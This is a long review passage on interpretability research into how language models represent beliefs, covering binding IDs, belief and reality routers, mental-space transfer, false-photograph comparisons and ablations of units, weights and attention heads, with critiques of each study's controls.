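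The researchers also haven't identified the payload. To investigate, they blocked the second visibility sentence's access to earlier sentences, then restored it one layer at a time. Blocking any of the sentences they tried made the swap less effective. Some of this loss is unsurprising, because the visibility sentence depends on the characters' IDs, which form by about layer 15. But the swap remained less effective when they restored access only after that layer, so the visibility sentence must also retrieve something else. Prakash and colleagues suspect that the payload is the observed character's ordering ID, which the model could then use to find the right drink, but they call this speculation.

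In a story with two characters, "Bob sees Carla" has the same consequences as "Bob knows everything in this story", so the payload could also be a general sign that Bob is informed. A story with three characters could distinguish these possibilities, since Bob might see Carla but not Dave. But none of the three models consistently solved such stories when they included statements about who sees whom.

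### How far the account holds

Swaps in Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct gave the same overall pattern, though the researchers swapped only whole vectors there and did not look for subspaces. The evidence from BigToM, again in Llama-3-70B-Instruct, is more limited because its stories do not allow every experiment. Where the same swap was possible, it worked in similar layers:

| Vectors swapped | Information | CausalToM | BigToM |
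|---|---|---|---|
| Final token | Position of the answer | 34–52 | 33–51 |
| Final token | The answer itself | After 56 | After 59 |
| Visibility sentence | Who saw what | 10–23 | Up to 17 |
| Question and answer | Who saw what | After 31 | After 26 |

In one BigToM pair, the base answer was "almond milk" and the donor answer was "thrilling plot". Swapping in only the donor's position vector changed the base answer to "oat milk", which is hard to explain unless the vector encoded something like "the first of the two".

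But the subspaces differed considerably between the two collections, even where they seemed to hold the same kind of information. Prakash and colleagues hope that understanding such mechanisms will help to detect theory of mind from inside a model, but a detector fitted to the directions the model uses for CausalToM might miss the same process in other stories.

A researcher could also apply a detector to the wrong word. Bob's name comes before "beer", so its vector cannot contain the drink. *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (2026) points out that an earlier token can still hold an address that a later token associates with the value, which here is the drink. So failing to decode "beer" from the word "Bob" does not show that "Bob" plays no part in retrieving it.

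The account most clearly falls short on longer lists. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025; Atticus Geiger also co-wrote the lookback paper) tested nine models with two to 72 billion parameters. The models read texts such as "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam" and then answered a question about who loves what. Position was a reliable guide in short lists, but it explained only about 20% of the model's behaviour in the middle of a list of 20 such groups. The models also used the name in the question to find what went with it, and used direct pointers to the answer word.

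Gur-Arieh and colleagues scored how closely different theories predicted one small model's answer probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 1. A theory based on position alone scored 0.44, worse than assuming that all answers were equally likely (0.50). Combining all three mechanisms scored 0.95. The texts they used did not involve belief, and the experiment with tea shows that position did control the answer in CausalToM. But in a conversation that mentions dozens of people and things, ordering IDs are probably only part of how a model distinguishes them.

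CausalToM also differs from most false-belief tasks in that nobody in its stories empties, refills or moves anything. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (Oh and Demberg, 2026) suggests how models handle such changes. Its puzzles give the contents of several boxes and then swap two of them. Four Gemma and Llama models seemed to leave the original records unchanged and apply the swap only when asked the question. In a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model, the researchers replaced the attention pattern of one group of heads with the pattern from a text that required a different address. This raised the model's score for the object at that address by 6.79, compared with 0.26 in a control where the address stayed the same. The result is independent evidence for a lookback-like process, and the experiment tests the attention step more directly than swapping vectors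 before and after it.

Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, also found that models gather the relevant information when the question arrives instead of updating a picture of the world throughout the text. In CodeLlama-13B, probes at the last token predicted whether an object was in the queried box with almost 90% accuracy, but correctly placed objects across all the boxes less than 30% of the time. The model handled putting an object into a box much like a lookback, but it handled removal with a tag that suppressed the object everywhere, which led to errors.

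Such a tag could cause errors in a story about false belief. Suppose Anne removes the marble from the basket while Sally is out, and the model has to complete "Sally thinks the basket contains the". The correct answer is "marble", but a tag that suppresses this word everywhere would make the model less likely to give it. Tang and colleagues studied boxes without any characters, so further experiments are needed to test whether this happens in stories about belief.

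### Would bookkeeping count as belief?

The IDs show that the model has a general procedure, not just memories of particular stories, because the procedure works for arbitrary names and drinks. They also meet one of the four conditions for a model of another mind, since the address ties each drink to a particular person. The evidence on the other three is weaker. The stories state who can see whom, so the model does not have to work out what Bob perceived. All the questions are about what a character believes, not what the character will do.

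A more basic problem is that no character in CausalToM ever has a false belief. Bob either knows what is in a container or has no belief about it. When he does have a belief, asking what he believes the jar contains has the same answer as asking what he put in it. The binding and answer lookbacks could therefore just look up who did what, without representing beliefs.

The BigToM experiments come closer, because their pairs differ in whether the character's belief is true or false, and swapping the information about what the character saw changed the answer. Steele and colleagues add behavioural evidence from stories about two coats of paint, where changing which painter the observer saw changed the inferred belief in 99% of cases. They explain the inference with the lookback mechanism described by Prakash and colleagues, but their swaps test the value slot and the router, and they say that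 showing the router is a lookback pointer would require testing the attention step.

Bookkeeping can produce correct answers about false beliefs in simple cases. Suppose Bob fills a jar with beer and leaves, and Carla then replaces the beer with coffee. If the jar keeps its ID, "beer" has the address "character 1, object 1" and "coffee" has the address "character 2, object 1". A question about Bob and the jar leads to "beer", which is what he believes, although nothing in the network marks the belief as false. But if Bob watches Carla make the swap, the same address still leads to "beer", which is now the wrong answer, so the visibility step would have to override it.

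The model's triples might be enough for someone who accepts Butterfill and Apperly's minimal theory of mind. Each triple links a character, a container and its contents, much as a registration in their theory links an agent, an object and a place. But a registration has to change when the agent encounters the object again, so the triples are enough only if the visibility step updates them correctly. That step turns a record of who did what into a record of who knows what, and Prakash and colleagues could not identify its payload.

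## Whether the belief mechanism is specific to minds

Suppose a painting shows a red cup as blue. To complete "In the painting, the cup is", a language model has to keep the painted colour separate from the real one. This is like separating Anna's false belief from reality, except that the painting example involves no beliefs. If the model uses the same mechanism for both, that mechanism may not be specific to minds.

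Steele and colleagues examined this in two preprints from July 2026. In the paper on belief, they study how a model separates what someone believes from what is true, mainly in models with 7 and 14 billion parameters. In the paper on mental spaces, they ask whether models use the same mechanism for paintings, the past and hypothetical situations, and their main tests use models with about 3 billion parameters.

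### One slot and two routers

The paper on belief uses a story in which Anna believes the cup is blue, but it is red. Besides questions about her belief and the cup's actual color, the paper includes a neutral prompt, in which the model completes only "The cup is".

The researchers used distributed alignment search to find a small subspace, the value slot, at the colour word. Swapping this subspace changes the answer about Anna. They then applied it, unchanged, to the question about reality, and did the same in the other direction. If the subspace stored the colour specifically as Anna's belief, swapping it should have little effect on answers about reality. It kept 89 to 95% of its effect in the main results for Qwen2.5 and Mistral, and slightly less in OLMo-2. The result held at five depths in the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, and in the 14-billion version it also held when the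 texts described materials instead of colours.

The routers are at the last token of the question. To find them, the researchers copied a small part of the final vector from a donor text about a different object in a third colour, for example one in which somebody believes a bowl is green. They put it into the text about the cup, at the end of "The cup is", which the model would normally complete with the real colour, red. The answer should become "green" if the copied part carried a colour, or "blue", the colour Anna believes the cup to be, if it only selected belief over reality.

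The answer became the believed colour every time, and never the donor's. A donor about reality had the opposite effect on questions that the model would normally answer with the believed colour. But a router trained for one direction did little in the other:

| Model | Value slot: effect kept on the other question | Belief router used for reality | Reality router used for belief |
|---|---|---|---|
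| Qwen2.5-14B | 95% | 16% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92% | 6% | 8% |
| Mistral-7B | 89% | 0% | 0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 87% | 1% | 0% |

The two right-hand columns give the effect as a share of what the correct router achieves. The paper reports leaks of up to 28% in some other Qwen runs, below the 30% limit the researchers set before testing Mistral and OLMo-2. In one chat model, a router trained on texts with "believes" also worked with "reckons" and "is convinced", so it was not responding to only one verb.

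Removing a router had a large effect in Qwen2.5-7B, as it did in OLMo-2. Accuracy fell from 60% to zero on belief questions and from 77% to 2% on reality questions, while removing the wrong router or a random subspace changed little. However, the low starting scores are a weakness. The seven-billion-parameter Qwen models passed the researchers' accuracy thresholds for both questions on only one of five samples of texts, whereas the 14-billion version passed on all five.

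One control also failed in the Qwen models: copying the belief router into a question that was already about belief should have changed nothing, but it partly disrupted the answers. The researchers think the donor texts produce slightly unusual activations. The copied part may therefore carry more than an instruction to report the belief.

These results also show how the probe at the colour word could mislead researchers. In the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B, it made no errors in layers 1 to 28. This is not very surprising, because "believes" or "in reality" appears a few words earlier and attention heads can copy that information forward. A researcher who trusted the probe would look for the belief mechanism at the colour word instead of at the question.

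### Being told a belief and working it out

A belief is asserted if the text states it, as in "Anna believes the cup is blue". Carol's belief about the cup that Anna and Ben paint is derived, because the model has to work it out from whom she saw. Steele and colleagues trained one subspace on each kind of belief and tested it on the other kind.

In the models without chat training, each subspace kept 74 to 97% of its effect on the other kind of belief. In the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B, the subspace for derived beliefs kept 89% of its effect on asserted ones, but the subspace for asserted beliefs kept only 47% of its effect on derived ones. Each subspace had eight dimensions, and the two shared about three. Most of the control therefore seems to come from the shared dimensions, and derived beliefs involve something extra, which the researchers suspect chat training enlarges.

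To test how each kind of belief depends on what the character saw, they changed the text itself. Switching which painter Carol sees changed the answer about her derived belief in 99% of 200 stories in Qwen2.5-7B, 98.5% in Qwen2.5-14B and 99.5% in Mistral-7B. When the text already stated the belief, adding a sentence about who saw whom left the answer unchanged in every case in both Qwen models and in 95% of cases in Mistral.

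A model that repeated the colour of the painter named after "sees" would produce the same flips. The researchers attribute the derivation to a lookback but have not located the components that carry it out.

A behavioural test with gpt-4o-mini is harder to explain with such a simple rule. Each story stated a character's belief about an object's colour and then had someone repaint the object. The model gave the new colour in 91% of cases when the character saw the repainting, and the old colour in 84% of cases when the character did not. When the text restated the original belief after the character had seen the repainting, the model returned to the original colour every time. The model therefore did not always rely on the last event, and what the character saw did not always override the stated belief. The test had only 80 stories, and nobody has examined the internal process behind the answers.

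### Paintings, the past and hypothetical situations

The paper on mental spaces takes its name from a theory by the linguist Gilles Fauconnier. In his theory, expressions such as "in the painting", "yesterday" and "Anna believes" each set up a partial situation, a mental space, in which an object can have properties it lacks in reality. Fauconnier treats all these cases as one operation. Formal semanticists, who study meaning using logic, treat them separately because different inferences are valid in each.

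Steele and colleagues trained an eight-dimensional subspace to control the answer in one kind of space, such as "If things were different, the cup would be blue". They then applied it to other kinds, including beliefs, paintings and the past, without training it again. If f is the share of answers it changes in another kind of space, r the share that a random subspace of the same size changes, and m the share the trained subspace changes in its own kind, the transfer index is

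(f − r) / (m − r).

An index of 0 means the subspace does no better than a random one, and 1 means it works as well in other kinds of space as in its own. In Qwen2.5-3B, for example, a trained subspace changed all answers in its own kind of space and about 83% in other kinds. Random subspaces changed up to 38%, so the index is (0.83 − 0.38) / (1 − 0.38), or about 0.73.

| Model | Transfer index, average of three runs | Range |
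|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.73 | 0.67–0.78 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.89 | 0.88–0.89 |
| Falcon3-3B | 0.71 | 0.66–0.74 |

The researchers had decided in advance to call the mechanism shared if the index reached 0.7. Pythia's index was well above that. The other two models averaged at least 0.7 but fell below it in at least one run, so much of the control in those models may be specific to each kind of space. Subspaces trained on paintings transferred least well. By contrast, one trained on the past also controlled answers about the future, which it was not trained on, in 81 to 90% of cases.

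Subspaces transferred slightly better between belief and the spaces for hypotheticals and possibilities than between other unrelated kinds of space, so belief did not stand out. Probe results were similar. The spaces fell into loose groups, and belief was closest to reported speech ("Anna said") but no further from hypotheticals than from the remaining kinds. Beliefs and reports both belong to a person, so their similarity might reflect some information about people, or only the name in both kinds of sentence.

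Some of the transfer could have a simpler explanation, because a subspace that held only the colour the model was about to name would work for both beliefs and paintings. The researchers tested this with a painting donor in a different colour, as in their paper on belief. The answer changed to the painting colour in the original text, and the donor's colour appeared in at most 13% of cases. This supports the idea of a router for paintings, but the test did not cover transfer from one kind of space to another.

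### How a shared router can coexist with separate ones

Belief and reality have separate routers, while belief, paintings and the past share one. Steele and colleagues reconcile these findings by treating reality as the default. In their paper on belief, models completed "The cup is" with the real colour in 75 to 100% of cases. The shared router moves the model away from that default, towards a belief, a painting or the past, and the reality router moves it back.

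An instruction to depart from reality cannot be the whole mechanism. If Anna believes the cup is blue, a painting shows it as green, and it is really red, that instruction doesn't determine whether to answer "blue" or "green". Something more specific must determine the answer. The researchers say it is still open whether the routers for two of these spaces, such as Anna's belief and the painting, would turn out to be distinct if tested against each other.

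Texts that combine spaces, such as one about someone who used to believe the cup was blue and now believes it is red, offer some evidence. In Qwen2.5 and OLMo-2 models with seven to 14 billion parameters, the routers for the past and present beliefs were entirely separate, but in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model the value slot kept 90% of its effect when transferred from one belief to the other. The pattern was the same for paintings of photographs, paintings that someone has beliefs about, and beliefs about beliefs, such as what Anna thinks Ben thinks. For beliefs about beliefs, the slot and router results each come from a single model.

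The method may account for some of the separation. A subspace trained to distinguish past from present belief will pick out whatever differs between them, which is mostly tense, as the researchers acknowledge. Similarly, a subspace trained to distinguish a belief from reality may mainly pick out what makes the belief non-actual, a property it shares with a painting. So whether two routers look shared or separate depends partly on the contrast used to train them.

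### Three readings of the evidence

The network may have no model specific to minds, and may represent Anna's belief as just another situation in which the cup is blue. The shared slot, the transfer between spaces and the lack of a boundary around belief all fit this reading. But the transfer tests used models of about three billion parameters, and Steele and colleagues report in their paper on belief that Qwen2.5-3B could not reliably keep a belief separate from a conflicting reality, even with worked examples. A more capable model might still represent beliefs differently from other situations.

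The texts in both preprints also leave out cases like that of Sally and her lost marble, in which a belief depends on how the person thinks of the object. If Anna doesn't know that a cup is Ben's birthday present, she can believe the cup is blue and still not say "blue" when asked what color Ben's present is. But a photograph of the cup shows Ben's present whether or not anyone knows what it is. A network that treated Anna's belief like a photograph would wrongly predict that she would say "blue".

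The paper on mental spaces includes results that weaken another reading, in which the mind-specific part is the step from seeing to believing. The case for this reading is that a painting doesn't see anything, and only derived beliefs depended on who saw whom. Steele and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-14B texts in which it had to work out a painting's colour instead of reading it off. A subspace trained on derived beliefs controlled these colours almost completely (99.6%). Subspaces for asserted values showed hardly any preference for asserted over derived values in other spaces. The network therefore seems to treat derived colours alike, whether they follow from what a character saw or from facts about a painting.

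That result concerns the colour only after the network has derived it. The components that get from "Carol sees Anna" to "blue" could still be specific to minds, or they could handle anything that records only part of what happens. Testing the network on a security camera that films Anna but not Ben would help to distinguish these possibilities, because the camera's recording, like Carol's belief, depends on what was in view. If the same components process both, they track access to information, and the network must represent elsewhere whatever distinguishes Carol from a camera.

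The remaining interpretation is that a general mechanism still models minds when the network applies it to them. None of the four conditions for a model of Carol's mind requires the network to use the parts involved only for that purpose. Similarly, people can remember friends' birthdays even though they presumably use the same memory for train times. Whether the network models Carol's mind depends on whether the slot, the router and the lookback together represent her belief.

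They meet the condition that the represented colour can differ from reality. The visibility swap suggests that the colour depends on what Carol saw, though the rule about "sees" could also explain this. The evidence that the colour is tied to her is weaker. The texts that contrast belief with reality have only one believer, so they show that the router selects belief over reality but not that it selects Carol's belief over Dave's. Prakash and colleagues found addresses that tie drinks to characters, but nobody has shown how those addresses work with the router.

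Nobody has tested the condition about action. All these experiments have the model name a colour, or sometimes a material, and none tests whether changing the slot or the router changes what the model expects Carol to do. It might not, because separate subspaces were found to control reporting a colour and applying a rule to it. The evidence also comes from one research group, a few sentence patterns and models that are small by current standards.

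This last reading nevertheless seems the most plausible, because a network that had learned to track what holds in paintings, stories and the past would gain little from learning a separate mechanism for beliefs. It would also make the modelling of minds harder to detect or prevent. A monitor on the shared router would also flag descriptions of paintings and last year's weather, and removing the router could damage the network's handling of fiction and the past. A more useful monitor would have to detect a combination, such as a non-actual colour together with a particular person and what that person perceived.

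### What the false-photograph task showed in people

Psychologists faced the same problem with children. In 1990 Deborah Zaitchik introduced a task in which a camera takes an instant picture of an object, someone moves the object while the picture develops, and the child has to say where the object is in the picture. It closely resembles the Sally-Anne test, except that the outdated information is in a photograph instead of Sally's head. According to *Why Do Children Who Solve False Belief Tasks*, most three-year-olds fail both tasks and most four-year-olds pass both. That would make sense if young children had trouble with any representation that conflicts with the present, not just with beliefs.

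Other groups did better with photographs than with false beliefs. Leekam (2016), in *Social cognitive impairment and autism*, reports that autistic children often failed the false-belief task, or passed it very late, but excelled with photographs. *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding* reports a similar difference in deaf children whose hearing parents did not sign. It also describes four deaf adults in Nicaragua who had grown up without an established language and used their own gestures. They had difficulty with false beliefs, but all four knew that a face-down photograph would show the toy duck that was on the chair when the photograph was taken, not the truck that had since replaced it.

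Brain imaging also seemed to support the idea that the mechanism is specific to minds. Several regions are more active when adults read stories about false beliefs than when they read about outdated photographs. *Taking common ground into account* lists the temporo-parietal junction on both sides of the brain, the precuneus and the medial prefrontal cortex. Researchers now often use this contrast to locate the areas involved in theory of mind.

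The comparison is flawed, however, because an outdated photograph still correctly shows how things were when someone took it, while Sally's belief is wrong about where the marble is now. An outdated signpost is a better match because, like Sally's belief, it misrepresents the present. In one version of the task, a sign points to an ice cream van at the playground, the van moves to the church, and the child has to say where the sign shows the van to be.

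Much of the apparent specificity disappeared when researchers used signs instead of photographs. Leekam reports that typically developing children's scores on signs and beliefs were strongly correlated, even after researchers controlled for age and photograph scores. Training on either signs or beliefs could improve scores on the other, but training did not carry over between photographs and beliefs. Autistic children did as badly on a similar task with signals as on false beliefs. Leekam concludes that they have difficulty understanding representations in general, not only mental ones.

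The brain data are mixed. *Left inferior-parietal lobe activity in perspective tasks* (Arora, Weiss and colleagues, 2015) summarises two studies that compared stories about beliefs, signs and photographs. An area in the right parietal lobe responded more to beliefs than to signs, and no more to signs than to photographs, which fits a mechanism specific to minds. The corresponding area on the left responded equally to beliefs and signs, and more to both than to photographs, which fits a mechanism for differing perspectives of any kind. A study that used only photographs as a control could not have distinguished the two mechanisms.

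A difference in difficulty can also distort the comparison. Adults in *Multisession Anodal tDCS on the Right Temporo-Parietal Junction Improves Mentalizing Processes* answered questions about photographs faster and more accurately than questions about beliefs. Some of the extra brain activity during belief questions could therefore be due to effort.

### Comparison cases for a network

Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) applied the photograph contrast to 11 language models in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*. They used ten stories of each kind to find the 1% of units that responded most to false beliefs. Switching these units off hurt performance on false-belief tests no more than switching off random units. Switching off units picked by comparing hard sums with easy ones hurt it more.

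*On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues, 2026) used many more stories, including one about an out-of-date bus timetable. In its 20 models, switching off the selected units did lower theory-of-mind scores. But in the models tested further, it lowered object-tracking scores by a similar amount. Belief stories probably require more object tracking than the control stories, so subtracting one from the other leaves that difference in.

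Closely matched texts would make a better test. Suppose Anna paints a house blue and Ben later paints it red:

| What else happens | The model completes | Right answer | Wrong about the present? | About a mind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carol sees Anna paint it, but not Ben | "Carol thinks the house is" | Blue | Yes | Yes |
| Carol sees both of them paint it | "Carol thinks the house is" | Red | No | Yes |
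| A camera photographs it before Ben starts | "In the photograph the house is" | Blue | No | No |
| A map shows its colour before Ben starts, and nobody updates the map | "According to the map, the house is" | Blue | Yes | No |
| A film set in the town shows it as blue | "In the film the house is" | Blue | No | No |

A researcher could train a subspace on Carol's false belief and apply it unchanged to the other cases. If it worked equally well for the photograph, the map and the film, it would be part of the general machinery for non-actual spaces. If it worked for the map but much less well for the photograph and the film, it would handle misrepresentation, as the signpost results suggest for children. If it worked only for Carol's two beliefs, it would be a good candidate for a mind-specific mechanism. The test has to include her true belief because a subspace that responded only to outdated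 colours should fail there.

Researchers could also use these cases to test the step from seeing to believing. They could replace Carol with a camera that films only one painter, find the components that make the answer depend on which painter it films, and check whether the same components make the answer depend on which painter Carol sees. Other versions could include things that apply only to people, such as Ben telling Carol about the red paint, or Carol not realising that the house is the one she has just inherited.

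The texts should also use the same colours and be similar in length and wording, and the model should be about equally accurate on every kind. If it answers 95% of the photograph questions correctly but only 70% of the belief questions, a component that matters more for beliefs may just be one the model needs for harder questions.

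## Finding which neurons, attention heads and weights matter

The value slot and the router are directions in the residual stream. Every layer can add to the residual stream, so finding these directions does not show which components put the information there or which ones use it. A researcher needs to identify those components to remove a model's ability to track beliefs, or to check whether further training has altered it. They could be whole layers, attention heads, single units or single weights. A unit is one number among the activations, so its value depends on the text, while a weight is a number the network learned in training and stays the same for every text.

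### Selecting parts and removing them

One way to find candidates is to look for units that respond more strongly to belief stories than to matched control stories. For each unit, the researcher calculates

t = (m_B − m_C) / √(s_B²/n_B + s_C²/n_C),

where m is the unit's average value, s its standard deviation and n the number of stories, for belief stories (B) and controls (C). A large t means that the averages differ by more than the unit's usual variation can easily explain. Like a probe's accuracy, this is only a correlation.

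In ablation, a researcher removes part of the network and measures what the model can no longer do. Removing an attention head usually means setting its output to zero. Zero can be an unusual value for a head whose output is normally large, so some researchers substitute an average instead.

Testing millions of weights one by one would take far too long. Many studies therefore begin with an estimate, the Fisher score of each weight θ_i:

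F_i = average of (∂ log P(right answer) / ∂θ_i)².

A weight's score is high if a tiny change in the weight would noticeably change the probability of the right answer. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that ranking weights by such scores can miss effects that later computation cancels or amplifies, so researchers still have to remove high-scoring weights to check whether they matter.

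### Belief or context?

Suppose that removing one attention head has the following effect on 200 questions of each kind. The numbers are invented for illustration.

| Question about a false-belief story | Head intact | Head removed |
|---|---|---|
| Where does Sally think the marble is? | 90% | 60% |
| Where was the marble at the start? | 90% | 62% |

Accuracy falls by 30 percentage points on the first question and by 28 on the second, which has the same answer but doesn't involve a mind. The two-point difference is well within the sampling error of about six points. The head probably helps the model retrieve earlier information from a text, and accuracy on belief questions falls because they depend on that retrieval. A researcher who asked only the first question might conclude that the head is specific to theory of mind. The case for that would be much stronger if accuracy on the second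 question had stayed at 88%.

An easier control could have hidden the problem. Suppose the model answers 75% of belief questions and 99% of control questions correctly, and removing the head lowers the log odds of a correct answer by 1 on both. Accuracy would fall to about 52% on the belief questions but only to about 97% on the control questions, because the model started with higher accuracy on the control.

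A part counts as specific to belief only if it matters more for questions about belief than for other questions that were equally hard before it was removed and require similar use of the story. Most studies also remove random parts of the same size to check whether the network is simply fragile. This check is useful but easy to pass, because most randomly chosen parts matter little for anything.

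### Model units and human neurons

*Unveiling theory of mind in large language models* (Jamali, Williams and Cai, 2023), an early search for belief units, copied an experiment on the human brain. That experiment recorded 212 single neurons in the dorsal medial prefrontal cortex, an area associated with theory of mind, while participants listened to pairs of short stories. In one pair, Ned and a friend photograph an apple on a tree, and the wind then blows the apple to the ground either while Ned is away or while he is watching. Of the 212 neurons, 49 (23%) fired differently depending on whether the character's belief was true or false.

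The researchers gave almost the same material, 76 stories, to models from the Falcon, LLaMA, Pythia and GPT-2 families. They averaged each residual-stream unit's values over the words of the question, which were identical within a pair, and tested whether these averages differed between true-belief and false-belief stories. Falcon-40b had the most responsive layer, in which 6.3% of units differed. In each model's most responsive layer, an average of 3.9% of units differed for models with at least 12 billion parameters, compared with 0.6% for those with up to seven billion. The larger models were also better at the task, though the best answered only 69% of false-belief questions correctly.

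Jamali and colleagues' figures give little support for the "striking resemblance" they saw to the brain. They counted a unit as responsive if its result was significant at the 5% level, and they describe no correction for testing every unit in every layer. If no unit responded to belief, one would normally expect about 5% to pass by chance, which is not far below the 6.3% they reported. Trott and colleagues, by contrast, corrected for multiple tests when comparing just 41 models.

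The true rate of false alarms was probably lower, since Falcon-40b had no responsive units up to layer 8. This is probably because the test treated the stories as unrelated, although the two stories in a pair share most of their words and so produce similar activations. A better way to estimate how many units pass by chance would be to swap the labels "true" and "false" within randomly chosen pairs and count how many units still pass.

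As a control, the researchers shuffled the words of each story, and far fewer units in the large models responded. That rules out an effect of vocabulary alone, but shuffling destroys the whole story as well as the belief in it. In another pair of stories, a boy's mother either puts fish in a jewellery box while he isn't looking or puts jewellery in it while he watches. A unit could tell these stories apart by responding to odd objects in boxes. Even a perfect detector of false beliefs would not represent what the boy believes is in the box.

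Jamali and colleagues also decoded the type of story from whole layers, with 81% accuracy in Falcon-40b. Decoding can't show whether the units cause the model's performance, although the researchers present it as a way to examine this. They removed no units, so the study leaves open whether any of the units affect performance.

### Localisers from brain imaging

The position of a brain region varies from person to person, so imaging studies often begin with a short standard task, called a functional localiser, that finds the region in each participant. Researchers then study the region during other tasks. In the version for language models, they switch off a fixed share of units, such as the 1% with the highest t values.

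Selecting a fixed share of units always produces a set, even if none of the units are informative. With ten belief stories and ten controls, as in the study by Jamaa and colleagues, and assuming normally distributed values, the top 1% of uninformative units would still have t values above roughly 2.5. Researchers therefore need to test the selected units on stories not used to select them, even before switching the units off. Such localisers have found units specialised for social tasks in some language models, but models differ considerably.

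Tsvilodub and colleagues used localisers to test whether theory of mind and pragmatic reasoning (working out what a speaker means beyond the literal words) depend on the same units, and report evidence that the two are integrated. If disabling a part of the network also impairs pragmatic reasoning, that part may still model other people, because understanding a hint requires thinking about the speaker. Impaired object tracking would be evidence against this, because following a marble from a basket to a box requires no thought about anyone's mind.

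### A few weights that damage much else

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, searched for individual weights. They calculated Fisher scores on stories about false beliefs and their true-belief controls, selected a tiny fraction of weights with the highest scores in each matrix, and excluded those that also mattered for ordinary web text. They then replaced the selected weights with the average of the other weights in the same matrix. In Llama-3-8B, they changed at most about 30 weights per million.

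The average score on the test stories fell from 62% to 49% in that model, while changing the same number of random weights had almost no effect. But six of the eight kinds of test story are controls in which the character's belief is true. In one, for example, somebody phones James to tell him that his keys are now in the cabinet. Averaging the reported scores separately for false and true beliefs gives a less tidy picture:

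| Model | False belief: intact | False belief: changed | True belief: intact | True belief: changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 57% | 26% | 63% | 57% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 78% | 80% | 55% | 42% |
| Qwen2-7B | 39% | 39% | 73% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49% | 19% | 73% | 52% |
| Jamba-1.5-Mini | 67% | 68% | 60% | 62% |

In Llama-3-8B, scores fell mostly on false-belief stories, as one would expect if the weights helped the model separate belief from reality. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2-7B, scores fell only on stories where the character knows the truth. The same procedure seems to have found weights with different functions in different models.

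The changed weights mattered for other abilities too. Most of the models became worse at repeating a passage word for word, especially a long one, and lost accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. The losses were larger for logical fallacies and moral scenarios than for global facts. Wu and colleagues connect this with theory of mind, but it could also be that the damage has more effect on questions that require close reading than on those the model can answer from memory.

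They attribute the result to changes in attention. Most current models encode word order by rotating the query and key vectors by an angle that depends on the token's position, so the match between two tokens depends on how far apart they are. The changed weights were concentrated in the parts of the query and key calculations where this rotation produces the strongest activations. Attention heads commonly direct most of their attention to the first token when nothing else matches, and changing the weights also disrupted this pattern. In one layer, more than 30% of these defaults shifted, so attention went to the wrong words. Jamba, which does not use rotation, was unaffected.

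This looks very much like the invented example, with a part that tracks context rather than belief. The reported drop in the theory-of-mind score may also be somewhat exaggerated, because the researchers tried 25 settings for the number of weights and reported the one that lowered the score most. Changing random weights is too weak a control to settle the matter. A fairer control would use the same method to find the weights that matter most for object tracking, then compare the effects of changing each set. One of the researchers nevertheless says, in Stevens Institute of Technology's announcement of the journal version, that models use position tracking to form internal "beliefs".

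### Belief heads in Mechanist

Mechanist is an automated research system that runs on the language model Claude Opus 4.7. Given a topic, it proposes hypotheses, runs experiments and checks the results. In one project, it compared three kinds of prompt. World Knowledge (WK) prompts ask for a fact, such as where the 2026 World Cup final takes place. Attributed Belief (AB) prompts state that James believes it takes place in Los Angeles, then ask the model to complete "James thinks the final is held in". Personal Belief (PB) prompts start with the same statement about James but end with "In reality, the final is held in", so the right answer is New Jersey. Despite their name, PB prompts ask for the fact, and they test whether the model still gives it after reading someone else's false belief.

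The system ranked attention heads by their Fisher scores for PB and AB, left out those that were important for plain facts, and set the outputs of the remaining candidates to zero. It accepted a set of heads as responsible for one kind of belief prompt only if removing them met four requirements:

- accuracy on that kind of prompt fell by at least 30 percentage points
- the fall exceeded the average for 20 random sets of heads by at least two standard deviations
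- accuracy on the other kind of belief prompt and on plain facts fell by no more than ten points
- perplexity on ordinary text rose by no more than 5%

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token, and lower is better. The weights that Wu and colleagues changed in Llama-3-8B raised it by about 21%, so they would have failed the last requirement. In Pythia-1B, the system found one AB head in layer 4 and three PB heads in layers 7, 9 and 12:

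| Prompt | Intact | AB head removed | PB heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| What James thinks (AB) | 86% | 34% | 100% |
| What is really the case (PB) | 78% | 71% | 21% |

Each removal damages one ability and largely spares the other, so general damage or a difference in difficulty cannot easily explain the result. This pattern also fits the separate routers that Steele and colleagues found for belief and reality.

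However, the heads may have nothing to do with minds. The AB prompt states the answer just before asking for it, so the model only has to repeat "Los Angeles". Every item offers two possible completions, so the 34% accuracy without the AB head is below chance, and the model usually gave the true location. Without the PB heads, it usually repeated "Los Angeles" even when asked about reality. The heads might control whether the model repeats what it has just read or answers from memory. A prompt in which a misprinted poster gives Los Angeles would test this, but the paper describes no such control.

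The location of the AB heads also suggests that they help with copying. In two small Qwen2.5 models, the AB head is in the first layer. The vectors it can use there encode only single words and their positions, not who believes what. It could still help with copying, for example by adding each word's identity to the next word's vector, which lets later heads continue a phrase that has occurred before.

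Wang and colleagues report that the AB ability appears very early in training. In Pythia-1B, whose developers released versions from throughout its 143,000 training steps, AB accuracy was already high at step 2,000, whereas PB accuracy rose later and more gradually. The effect of removing each set of heads grew along with the ability it supported, which is good evidence that the heads contribute to the answers. But Rivière and Jones found that success on proper false-belief tasks, where the model has to infer the belief, appears rather late in the Pythia and OLMo 2 models. Since the AB ability appears in the first 2% of training, it is more likely to be repetition than inference.

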